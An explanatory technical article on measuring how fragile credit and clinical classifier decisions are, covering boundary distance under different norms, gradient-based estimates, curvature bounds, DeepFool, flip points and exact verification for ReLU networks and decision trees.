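# Robustness measures for credit and clinical classifiers: distance to the decision boundary and its alternatives

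## What makes a scored decision fragile?

Lenders and hospitals often base decisions on a score. A statistical model uses data about one person, such as income and debts or age and blood pressure, to predict the probability that the borrower will repay or that the patient will fall ill. The institution then decides by comparing this probability with a cut-off. Computer scientists call the model together with its cut-off a classifier, and the individual data entries its features. Robustness measures quantify how easily such a decision would flip. The simplest is the distance from a person's data to the nearest data that would have received the other decision. Its main alternative is the flip probability, the chance that a random input error changes the decision.

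### A loan and a statin

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give the standard credit example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000. The applicant with the higher income is a counterfactual, a changed input that receives the other decision, and differs from the original by £15,000.

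A clinical example is the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to estimate, among other things, a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators, publishes the coefficients. The equations give a risk of 4.3% for a 65-year-old woman who has no diabetes, does not smoke, takes no relevant drugs and has normal kidney function, systolic blood pressure of 130 mmHg and total cholesterol of 4.8 mmol/L, of which 1.3 is the protective HDL kind. Her risk is just under a cut-off in the 2026 American guideline. According to Khan and Eaton's summary, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should recommend cholesterol-lowering treatment, usually a statin, from a risk of 5%, and may prescribe it after a discussion between 3% and 5%.

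Models of this type add up their terms in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Her log-odds are −3.10 and the cut-off's are −2.94. Her score margin, f(x), is the first number minus the second, or −0.16. The sign of f(x) determines the decision, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs for which f(x) is zero. For a neural network with two outputs, *FaiR-N* (2020) defines the boundary as the inputs on which the two outputs are equal, which is equivalent at a cut-off of 0.5.

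She would reach the 5% cut-off if her blood pressure were 142 mmHg instead of 130, or if she were 2.2 years older. At her age, each extra mmHg adds about 0.0128 to the log-odds. If she smoked and every other entry stayed the same, her risk would be 6.3%.

Some features cannot flip a decision on their own. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied one input at a time for an otherwise average woman of 50. They used the version of the equations that also counts heart failure, for which the American blood-pressure guideline sets a cut-off of 7.5% risk. Her risk moved only from 1.6% to 2.2% across the range of total cholesterol they tried, but from 1.4% to 8.2% across the range of systolic pressure. A high enough blood pressure therefore flips her decision, while no cholesterol value in that range does.

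### The smallest change that flips the decision

The boundary distance is the size of the smallest input change that flips the decision, under a stated way of measuring change. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, write the search for it as a minimisation: among all inputs that receive a different decision, find the one with the smallest distance from the original. (Strictly, an input lying on the boundary may still keep the old decision, and a hair's breadth more is needed. Nothing below turns on this.)

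The statin case shows why the definition needs its last clause. The woman is 2.2 years from the cut-off in age and 12.2 mmHg from it in blood pressure, so age looks nearer if we compare the bare numbers. But 12.2 mmHg is 1.6 in kilopascals, an SI unit, and on that scale blood pressure looks nearer, although neither she nor the equations have changed.

The problem gets worse when several features change at once. In a small invented example, a lender scores applicants on income and years in their current job. It standardises both features by subtracting the average over all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The score margin is the sum of the two standardised values, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, and equals the log-odds of repayment. The cut-off is a repayment probability of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, so the decision boundary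 is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. An applicant at (1, 1) has a score margin of 2 and a predicted repayment probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, so the lender approves her.

To get from her position to that line, the two features together must fall by 2. How large a change is that? The answer depends on the norm, the rule that turns changes in several features into one number:

- By Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares) her distance is √2, or 1.41. Both features fall by 1.
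- By the largest single change it is 1, again with both features falling by 1.
- By the sum of the changes it is 2, and here many changes tie. Income can fall by 2 while job tenure stays put, or the reverse, or the two can share the fall.

These distances are useful for different practical questions. A largest-change distance of 1 guarantees that the approval stands as long as both entries are off by less than one standard deviation, even if both errors are in the unfavorable direction. The sum suits cases where each unit of change takes someone effort, because the total effort matters. It also suits cases where only one entry is wrong, since that entry would have to be off by two standard deviations to change the decision. Euclidean length is a compromise between the two and is naturally linked to random errors that are independent and equally spread.

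### Units and scaling

Suppose the average income is €30,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000, and the average tenure is 6 years with a standard deviation of 4. The applicant then earns €40,000 and has held her job for 10 years. The table below shows her Euclidean distance to the decision boundary under four ways of recording these two facts. The model's coefficients are adjusted so that it makes identical decisions in every row.

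| Units | Distance | Nearest refused version of her |
|---|---|---|
| Euros and years | 8.00 | same income to within a cent, 8 years less tenure |
| Thousands of euros and years | 7.43 | €2,759 less income, 6.9 years less tenure |
| Tens of thousands of euros and years | 1.94 | €18,824 less income, 0.5 years less tenure |
| Standard deviations for both | 1.41 | €10,000 less income, 4 years less tenure |

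Her approval seems to depend entirely on her job tenure when her income is recorded in euros, but almost entirely on her income when it is recorded in tens of thousands of euros. A distance is therefore uninformative about fragility unless its units and norm are stated, and two distances are comparable only if they use the same units and norm.

Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a trained model. They fitted a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they looked for the nearest input with an exactly average prediction, which serves as the cut-off here. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Under plain Euclidean distance, with race restricted to its two recorded values, the nearest such input had an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score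 of 45.9. Rescaling the features by their standard deviations changed these values to 3.5 and 33.1. When distance was measured as the sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a value from the median), the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

The usual remedy is to rescale each feature by its spread. *GeCo* (2021), a program that searches for counterfactuals, puts each feature's change on a common scale, then takes a weighted combination of three quantities: the number of features changed, the sum of the changes and the largest change. *CaFA* (2025), a method for attacking models of tabular data, argues for standardised distance because features have different ranges, so the same numerical change can take much more effort in one feature than in another.

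Measuring changes in standard deviations is sensible, but the result depends on the population. At a bank whose customers' incomes vary twice as widely, a €10,000 loss of income would count as half a standard deviation instead of one. More importantly, a standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other, which may have little to do with how wrong one person's entry could be. Borrowers' ages vary widely, yet a lender that has seen a passport rarely gets an age wrong.

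Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject norms as the main measure of distance where someone is trying to cheat. Their example is a fraud detector that takes in the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. No norm gives a meaningful length to a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. They would instead measure what the change costs the cheat in money, and they allow an increase to cost more or less than an equal decrease. The boundary distance is then the cost of the cheapest change that flips the decision. They concede that these costs are harder for the defender to estimate than for the attacker, but point out that a lower bound is enough for a guarantee.

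### Calibrated, correct, robust

People who ask whether a score can be trusted often conflate three questions: whether the probability is calibrated, whether the decision is correct, and whether the decision would stay the same after a change.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and in the usual sense it is a property of groups. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, gives the example of a predicted 10% risk of death, which is right if about 10% of such patients die. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of models for joint replacement, distinguishes several levels of calibration. "Moderate" calibration requires the event rate to match the predicted risk among all patients with the same prediction, and "strong" calibration requires it to match for every combination of features.

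Whether a decision is correct depends on the outcome of the individual case, so a stable decision can still be wrong. Suppose the loan model is perfectly calibrated and the lender approves 100 applicants at (1, 1). About 88 will repay and 12 will not, which makes those 12 approvals mistakes. All 100 applicants are 1.41 from the boundary, so the lender cannot use distance to separate the good approvals from the bad ones. Conversely, an applicant at (0.05, 0.05) who repays her loan was correctly approved, even though a trivial error on her form would have reversed the decision.

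Scher and Trügler deliberately ask only whether a prediction changes, regardless of whether it was right to begin with. Their example is an insurer whose model rejects a client. If the client disputes the rejection, it helps the insurer to show that slightly different entries would have led to the same answer. That would be a fair reply to a complaint about a typing error, but it would not address a complaint that the model is unfair or badly fitted.

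The gap also appears between groups. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) presents a classifier that is similarly accurate on three classes, coloured brown, yellow and blue. The brown points lie markedly closer to a decision boundary than the others, a difference that an audit counting only errors would miss.

A decision's fragility depends on the cut-off. If the lender raises its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8, the applicant at (1, 1) keeps her probability of 0.88 and is still approved, but her Euclidean distance to the boundary drops from 1.41 to 0.43. Statistics alone cannot determine the cut-off. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* argues that it should reflect the harm of false alarms and the benefit of true ones, which vary with the setting.

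### Four sources of change

A decision based on a credit or clinical score might flip for several reasons, and the four below matter most. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 274 publications and found eight meanings of robustness, among them missing data and mistaken training labels. All four reasons appear in its list in some form.

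Measurement error can make a scored decision fragile. Someone may mistype an income, or a blood-pressure cuff may read high. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a large American health survey that takes three blood-pressure readings after five minutes of rest and averages them, which makes sense only if single readings differ. The woman in the statin example is 12 mmHg from her cut-off, but whether that margin is safe also depends on how large such errors usually are.

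An applicant who deliberately overstates her income is trying to cross the decision boundary, so the easiest change that would get her across matters more than the typical error. An input changed on purpose to flip the decision is called an adversarial example. Balendran and colleagues found that about 90% of the medical work on such attacks concerned neural networks trained on images, so classifiers that use tables of clinical data have had little of this testing.

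A scored decision can change when an institution re-estimates or replaces its model, because the boundary moves while the person's data stay the same. American doctors used a risk model called the Pooled Cohort Equations until the 2026 guideline replaced it with PREVENT. Earlier analyses, cited by Spitz and colleagues, projected that switching to PREVENT at the old cut-off of 7.5% would remove about 14.3 million adults from statin eligibility. But the guideline also lowered the cut-off and added other grounds for treatment. Comparing the old and new rules on the same survey data, Spitz and colleagues estimate that eligibility rose from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults aged 30 to 79, with about 16.5% gaining eligibility and 2.1% losing it.

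**The population can change**, shifting the link between entries and outcomes while the model and the person's entries stay the same. Spitz and colleagues report that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%, probably partly because of such a shift, although some of the excess may have been there from the start. In the loan example, suppose a recession lowers every applicant's true log-odds of repayment by 3 and the lender keeps using the old model. Applicants at (1, 1) now repay with a probability of 0.27, so the lender should refuse them under its own cut-off. The model still gives them a repayment probability of 0.88 and a boundary distance of 1.41.

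## How is the distance estimated from a gradient?

In the loan example, the decision boundary is a straight line, so basic geometry gives the distance to it. A neural network's boundary is usually a curved surface with no simple formula, so finding its nearest point takes a search. The linearised distance avoids the search by dividing the absolute score margin, |f(x)|, by the size of the gradient, both computed at the person's own data. The gradient lists how fast the score margin changes as each feature changes. A bank could compute this estimate for every customer overnight, but it can be far larger or smaller than the true distance.

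### From a tangent plane to a distance

Write δ for a change in the input, with one entry per feature, and ∇f(x) for the gradient. Close to x, a smooth score margin is nearly flat, so

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

where the last term multiplies each feature's change by its rate and adds up the results. The right-hand side is the tangent plane, which touches f at x and has the same slope there. It reaches zero when ∇f(x)·δ = −f(x). Many changes satisfy this equation, and the linearised distance is the size of the smallest.

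To find it, ask how far a change of size 1 can move the tangent plane at best. Mathematicians call this number the dual norm of the gradient, and g will stand for it here. A change of size r then moves the plane by at most r × g. Reaching zero takes a move of |f(x)|, so r must be at least |f(x)|/g, and a change in the best direction needs no more than that. Hence

linearised distance = |f(x)| / g.

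We say "dual" because g depends on the norm used to measure the input change. For the applicant at (1, 1), f(x) = x₁ + x₂ = 2 and the gradient is (1, 1).

- Under Euclidean length, the best change of size 1 moves both features by 0.71 and shifts f by 1.41. So g is 1.41, the gradient's own Euclidean length, and the distance is 2/1.41 = 1.41.
- If size means the largest single change, both features can move by a full unit, which shifts f by 2. Here g is the sum of the gradient's entries (ignoring signs), and the distance is 1.
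- If size means the sum of the changes, there is only one unit to share out, and f shifts by 1 however it is split. Here g is the largest entry of the gradient, and the distance is 2.

Unequal weights break the tie in the last case. If the model were f(x) = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the applicant's score margin would still be 2, but the smallest change as measured by the sum would be to lower income alone, by 1.33. The formula also works when the features have different units. With income in euros and tenure in years, the original model's gradient is (0.0001, 0.25). Its length is about 0.25, so the distance is 2/0.25 = 8.00, as found earlier.

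For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get log-odds, the formula is exact. The gradient is the list of weights, which is the same everywhere, so the tangent plane is the function itself. Changing the cut-off only shifts f by a constant, so the formula stays exact. At a cut-off of 0.8, for example, the applicant's score margin is 0.61, and dividing by 1.41 gives the correct distance of 0.43. The formula is no longer exact if the model contains squares or products of features. In the PREVENT equations, for instance, the effect of blood pressure varies with age. For the woman in the statin example, the formula is therefore exact if only her blood pressure changes and it stays in its present range, but not if her age changes too.

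### More than two possible decisions

Some models choose among several outcomes, giving each a score and picking the highest. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, extend the formula to this case. If the model picks class i, the linearised distance to the boundary with class j is

|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

with the dual norm in the denominator. The estimate for the decision as a whole is the smallest of these values over all the other classes. With two classes, fᵢ − fⱼ plays the part of f and the formula is the same as before.

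The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest alternative. Suppose another lender scores approval as x₁ + x₂, referral to a clerk as x₁ + 0.2 and refusal as 3 − x₁ − x₂. An applicant at (1, 1) gets scores of 2, 1.2 and 1. Referral has the second-highest score and is at a Euclidean distance of 0.8, but refusal is 0.35 away because the gap between approval and refusal closes faster as x₁ and x₂ fall.

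Elsayed and colleagues wanted a quantity they could increase during training to keep a network's training examples away from the boundary. They call exact computation of the distance intractable for deep networks, so they use the tangent plane instead. They add a small constant, such as one millionth, to the denominator to prevent numerical problems when the gradient is close to zero. Such gradients are common in trained classifiers, and one cause is easy to avoid.

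### Log-odds or probability?

The linearised distance depends on whether the formula uses log-odds or probabilities, even though the model's decision is the same either way. The applicant's probability is 0.881, which is 0.381 above the cut-off of 0.5. The gradient of the probability equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so its length is 0.105 × 1.41 = 0.148. Dividing the margin by this length gives an estimated distance of 2.56, but the true distance is 1.41. For an applicant at (2, 2), whose log-odds margin is 4, the same calculation gives 19.3 instead of 2.83.

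Linearising the probability inflates the distance because a probability cannot exceed 1, so its curve flattens as the log-odds grow. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probability rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of log-odds at the cut-off, 0.105 at a score margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. The formula divides by the rate at the current score as if it held all the way to the boundary. For this cut-off, the formula reduces to sinh(|f|)/g, where g is still the gradient size of the log-odds and sinh, the hyperbolic sine, grows exponentially. The safest approvals therefore get the most inflated distances. Close to the boundary, the choice between linearising the probability and linearising the log-odds matters little. In the statin example, the woman is 12.2 mmHg from her cut-off, and linearising her risk gives about 13.

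Published work differs on whether the formula uses logits or probabilities. Elsayed and colleagues write only of a "prediction score". *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses logits, the raw outputs whose difference is the log-odds in a two-class network, in the numerator. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes linearising the class probabilities instead. Two teams could therefore cite the same formula and report distances that differ several-fold for the same model and input.

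*FaiR-N*, which trains networks to equalise distances between groups, starts from the probability version and derives a relation equivalent to sinh(|f|)/g. To save computing time, it then drops the gradient and uses the log-odds gap as the distance. It argues that the two agree near the boundary, but this holds only if the gradient's size is close to 1. In the loan model the size is 1.41 everywhere, so the log-odds gap overstates every Euclidean distance by 41%, even near the boundary.

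### Errors in both directions

Using log-odds removes the saturation caused by converting a score to a probability, but a neural network's log-odds can also flatten. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) attributes vanishingly small gradients to the network function levelling off far from the boundary. Two functions of a single feature, x, show how curvature affects the distance estimate. Both have their boundary at x = 0, so the true distance at x = 2 is 2.

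For f(x) = 3 tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 3, the value at x = 2 is 2.89, the slope is only 0.21, and the linearised distance is 13.6. For f(x) = x³, the value at x = 2 is 8, the slope is 12, and the linearised distance is 0.67.

With one feature, the linearised distance is the score margin divided by the slope at the input, while the true distance is the margin divided by the average slope between the input and the boundary. The estimate divided by the true distance therefore equals the average slope divided by the slope at the input. This ratio is 1.45/0.21, or almost 7, for 3 tanh(x) and 4/12, or a third, for x³. A large linearised distance can mean that the boundary is far away, or only that the function is flat at the person's input.

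In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) measured the error on a trained 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes using 200 numbers per image. They located the nearest boundary points, which they call flip points, by numerical optimisation and compared the distances with those from Elsayed and colleagues' formula. For images very close to the boundary, the formula gave about half the computed distance. For images farther away, its estimates were also too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Saturation causes the opposite error, making the estimate too large. A single image network is weak evidence about credit or clinical models, but this result shows that the estimate does not always err in the same direction.

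In the same experiment, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary improved the estimate with little extra computation by searching along the gradient's direction until the decision changed. The resulting distance averaged 1.06 times the distance to the nearest flip point. The search failed for 7% of the data because the line left the set of valid images before it met a boundary. The gradient's direction was therefore useful even though its distance estimate was poor, but the angle between that direction and the direction to the nearest flip point tended to widen with distance.

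This search along the gradient gives the same distance whether the gradient is taken of the log-odds or the probability. Probability increases with log-odds, so the two gradients point in the same direction, and the applicant at (1, 1) gets 1.41 from either. The search ends at an input that receives the other decision, so the true distance to the boundary is at most the distance found.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far one can move in different directions before a linear approximation of a network's last internal layer stops closely matching the real values. In the network it tested, which was trained on handwritten digits, the approximation held about three times as far in the least sensitive directions as in the most sensitive ones. This is a problem for the linearised distance, because a short route to the boundary is likely to run in a sensitive direction, where the approximation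 fails sooner.

### A guaranteed lower bound

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a model with a small gradient but strong curvature is robust only to tiny changes in the input, because the gradient can grow quickly nearby. If the curvature has a known limit, we can calculate a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary instead of only an estimate.

Suppose the gradient changes by at most M for each unit of distance, with the change measured in the dual norm. At the input its size is g, so after a distance s it is at most g + Ms. Adding up these maximum rates along a path of length r shows that f can have changed by at most gr + Mr²/2. (*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a method for selecting features, starts from the same assumption to control the error of a tangent plane.) To reach the boundary, f must change by |f(x)|, so

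gr + Mr²/2 ≥ |f(x)|.

Solving this quadratic inequality for r gives

boundary distance ≥ (√(g² + 2M|f(x)|) − g) / M.

As M shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side approaches the linearised distance, |f(x)|/g. For any positive M, it is smaller than that distance. If M is very large, it is roughly √(2|f(x)|/M), and the gradient at the input hardly matters.

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) proves a version in which the limit M has to hold only within some radius R of the input. The boundary distance is then at least the smaller of R and |f(x)|/(g + RM/2). If M is the same at every radius, choosing R so that these two values are equal gives the formula above. The local version is useful for functions such as x³, whose gradient changes ever faster as x moves away from zero, so that no single M holds everywhere.

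The table applies the bound to the examples so far, with Euclidean length for the applicants.

| Function and input | True distance | Linearised distance | Guaranteed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, applicant at (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Probability, applicant at (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2.56 | 1.36 |
| Probability, applicant at (2, 2) | 2.83 | 19.3 | 2.11 |
| 3 tanh(x) at x = 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 1.49 |
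| x³ at x = 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The bound works well on saturated functions because M accounts for the curve being steeper elsewhere. It does not help with x³, where the slope falls on the way to the boundary but the bound must assume it could rise.

Finding M is the hard part. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes a limit on curvature that holds for all inputs, using the network's weights and the largest first and second derivatives of its activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The calculation is quick, but because the limit has to cover the most curved place anywhere, it can be much too pessimistic for a particular applicant.

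It also requires a smooth activation function, and many networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and its gradient jumps where they meet, so in general no finite M exists. An analyst who computes the curvature at a single input will get exactly zero and could mistake the network for a linear one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, caution that this zero is a very local result, so they measure how the gradient changes over a wider neighbourhood. They also derive the square-root expression above, along with a matching upper bound, by assuming that the loss function is quadratic near the input. Real networks are only approximately quadratic, so neither bound is guaranteed to hold for them.

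Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replace M with the largest error the tangent plane can make within a given radius. This error remains meaningful for ReLU networks. If the difference between the score margin and this error, divided by g, is at least as large as the radius, then no change within the radius can flip the decision. They say the error can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks, so they estimate it by sampling, which makes the result a heuristic.

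A rougher condition bounds the distance from both sides. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a step against the gradient of twice the linearised distance, which flips the sign of f if the gradient changes by no more than a third of its size along the step. The slope along the step is then at least two thirds of its starting value, so the boundary lies within 1.5 times the linearised distance. If the condition holds in every direction, the slope is also at most four thirds of its starting value, so the boundary is at least 0.75 times the linearised distance away. Checking gradients at a few points in that region can reveal a bad estimate but cannot prove that an estimate is good.

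### DeepFool

If one tangent plane is not accurate enough, the obvious remedy is to draw another one closer to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, made this into an algorithm for finding adversarial examples. For two classes and Euclidean length, it works as follows:

1. Compute f and its gradient at the current input.
2. Subtract f/‖∇f‖² times the gradient, which leads to the nearest point where the tangent plane is zero.
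3. If the decision has not changed, repeat from the new point.
4. Multiply the total change by a little more than 1 (they use 1.02), so that the final input lies just beyond the boundary.

With several classes, the method uses the ratio from the multi-class formula in each round to choose the nearest other class, then steps towards it. For other norms, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean length in the ratio, and the step direction changes accordingly.

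DeepFool needs only one round for logistic regression. With one feature, it is Newton's method, the classic procedure for finding where a function is zero. Further rounds correct a step that falls short of the boundary, but the algorithm stops once the decision changes, so it can't correct a step that overshoots. On x³, it moves from 2 to 1.33, then to 0.89 and 0.59, and the total change rises slowly from 0.67 towards the correct value of 2. On 3 tanh(x), the first step from 2 overshoots to −11.6, and the algorithm stops with a total of 13.6. It also overshoots when run on the applicant's probability, stopping after one round with a total of 2.56.

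DeepFool's final input receives the other decision, so the length of the total change is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes the same point about gradient-based searches for the smallest change in general. A single linearised distance is neither an upper nor a lower bound. DeepFool's upper bound may be loose, and its inventors acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy, which means it takes the best step available each time and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change overall.

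*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool on 1,000 small photographs and a standard image network. The share of DeepFool's changes that still flipped the decision dropped sharply only when the changes were shortened to about 90% of their original length, so DeepFool had typically gone too far. The changes also often failed to meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest line from an input to a smooth boundary does. This happens because each step follows the gradient at a new point, so the path can bend and end somewhere other than the nearest point on the boundary.

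Their remedy is to run DeepFool until it crosses the boundary, take the gradient there, and project the total change onto that direction. In one comparison, repeating these steps reduced the median change from 0.15 to 0.10 but took 32 gradient computations instead of 14. DeepFool's median change was therefore about 50% too large, and possibly more, since 0.10 is also an upper bound.

### Why the formula fails for decision trees

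The methods so far rely on a gradient that carries some information about the boundary, but a decision tree has no such gradient. It sorts inputs by a series of thresholds and gives all inputs in the same final group the same score, so the score is constant except for sudden jumps.

A decision tree with one split might approve applicants who earn more than €32,000, with f = 1 for approvals and f = −1 for refusals. Two approved applicants who earn €32,100 and €90,000 are €100 and €58,000 from the boundary, respectively. Both have a score margin of 1 and a gradient of zero, so the formula gives 1 divided by 0 for each. Software that adds a small constant to the denominator would return the same very large distance for both.

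The repairs that work for smooth models do not work here. Log-odds are as flat as probabilities. The gradient jumps at the threshold, so there is no finite M, and DeepFool cannot take its first step because a zero gradient gives it no direction. An analyst might instead estimate a slope by lowering the income and measuring the change in f. If the step is too short to reach the threshold, the slope is still zero. Otherwise, f falls by 2 and the formula returns half the step, regardless of the applicant's income. A step of €200 gives a distance of €100, and a step of €1,000 gives €500.

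Random forests and boosted trees add up or average many trees, which makes the steps in the score smaller and more numerous but leaves it flat between them. The score from a traditional credit scorecard that awards points for income bands is also flat between steps. One could fit a smooth model to approximate the tree and use that model's gradient, but this would estimate the distance to the smooth model's boundary. The distance to the tree's own boundary has to be calculated from the tree's thresholds.

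## How is the exact distance computed or bounded?

Suppose a program such as DeepFool finds a refused version of an approved applicant at a distance of 1.8. This is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A failed search gives no bound, because the program may have missed a refused version. A lower bound requires a proof that every input within some radius, say 1.2, is still approved, and a program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier. Together, the two results show that the distance is between 1.2 and 1.8. A complete method returns the exact distance, but it can take far longer.

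Many verifiers only determine whether a change of size r or less can flip the decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that a binary search over r turns these answers into a distance. If no change of size 1 flips the decision but some change of size 2 does, the program tries 1.5 next, and ten rounds shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Some verifiers may stop without an answer. Counting those cases as possible flips can make the distance too small but never too large, so it is still a valid lower bound.

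### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, find the nearest point on the boundary by constrained optimisation. For an input x, they look for the input x̂ that

minimises ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to f(x̂) = 0.

The solution is the nearest flip point, and its distance from x is the boundary distance. Extra constraints can keep each feature within its valid range or restrict it to whole numbers. On a 2017 laptop, one search took less than a second for a set of tumour measurements and about five seconds for census records, which mix numbers and categories.

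A neural network's boundary can bend, so several flip points may each be the nearest in their own neighbourhood. A solver that stops at one of them may miss a closer one elsewhere, so the distance it returns is only guaranteed to be an upper bound. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked for this on their network for ships and planes by running three optimisation packages and an algorithm of their own. The solvers almost always arrived at the same point, and for fewer than 5% of images some of them found a closer one. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they found the nearest flip point, since solvers that start from the same input can all miss it.

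The earlier finding that the linearised distance was too small on this network depends on these computed distances. If the solvers missed closer flip points, the true shortfall is somewhat smaller.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also compared flip points with a common type of attack, which looks for the change that most favours the wrong class within a maximum size, called the budget. For one image and a budget of 0.5, the attack returned an adversarial example at a distance of 0.494, although they had found a flip point at 0.178. The attack doesn't minimize distance, so the distance it returns mostly reflects the budget. For another image, the nearest flip point they found was 2.14 away, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 would have found nothing.

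### Integer programs for ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, an exact answer is possible because the network is linear within each of its flat pieces. Take a tiny network with one feature:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) − 0.5

At x = 2, both units are active, the score margin is 2.5 and the slope is 2, so the linearised distance is 1.25. We can find the exact distance by going through the patterns of active and inactive units.

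- If both units are active, f(x) = 2x − 1.5, which is zero at x = 0.75. But the second unit is active only above 1, so this solution is not valid.
- If only the first is active, f(x) = x − 0.5, which is zero at x = 0.5. This lies between 0 and 1, as the pattern requires, and is 1.5 away from the input.
- If both are inactive, f(x) = −0.5. The nearest such input is x = 0, at a distance of 2.
- The second unit can't be active without the first.

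The exact distance is therefore 1.5. Larger networks have too many patterns to list by hand, so analysts pass the problem to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit receives a and outputs y = max(0, a), and that a lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. A variable z, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active, and four constraints tie the variables together:

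y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ Uz, y ≤ a − L(1 − z)

When z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal a, and when z = 0, the first and third force y to be zero. The program minimises the size of the input change, subject to these constraints for every unit and the requirement that the score margin reach zero. If size is measured by the largest change or the sum of the changes, the objective can be written in linear form. Euclidean length needs a quadratic objective, which many solvers also accept.

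Computation time grows because each unit that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of possible patterns, so fifty such units allow about 10¹⁵. Solvers skip most of these patterns by temporarily letting z take fractional values. The relaxed problem is much easier, and its minimum cannot exceed the true one. If the relaxed minimum for a group of patterns is larger than the distance to an input already known to flip the decision, the solver can discard the whole group. In the worst case, this saves little time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means a proposed flip is quick to check, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in reasonable time as networks grow.

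Small radii are easier to verify than large ones, because fewer units can switch between active and inactive. The encoding also relies on the network being piecewise linear, so this program could only approximate the networks that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied, which have smooth activation functions.

### Distance to a leaf of one tree

The exact distance is much easier to compute for a single decision tree. The inputs that reach the same final group, or leaf, fill a box defined by one interval per feature. To move an input into a leaf, we only need to change the features that lie outside their intervals, moving each one to the nearest end of its interval.

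A hypothetical tree approves an applicant at (2, 4). One of its two refusing leaves covers x₁ between 3 and 5 and x₂ of at most 2. The gaps are 1 and 2, since x₁ must rise from 2 to just above 3 and x₂ must fall from 4 to 2. The other refusing leaf covers every input with x₂ above 6.5.

| Refusing leaf | Gap in x₁ | Gap in x₂ | Largest change | Euclidean length | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
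| x₁ from 3 to 5, x₂ at most 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 3 |
| x₂ above 6.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The boundary distance is 2, 2.24 or 2.5, the smallest entry in the column for the chosen norm. The norm also determines which leaf is nearest. The same calculation gives correct distances for the one-split income tree, where the gradient formula failed.

Chen and colleagues prove that the calculation for the largest-change norm takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree (its tests and leaves). Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) achieve the same speed for the other common norms in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. An institution that uses one tree can therefore compute exact distances for all of its customers.

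### Why several trees must be combined

For random forests and boosted trees, checking each tree separately can make a safe decision look unsafe. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that decide by majority vote. An input has a feature with value 11, which an attacker can change to anything from 9 to 13. One tree changes its vote if the value falls to 10 or below, and another does if it rises above 12. Each of these trees can be fooled, and two wrong votes would flip the decision. But no single value fools both trees, so the attacker can change at most one vote and the decision is safe.

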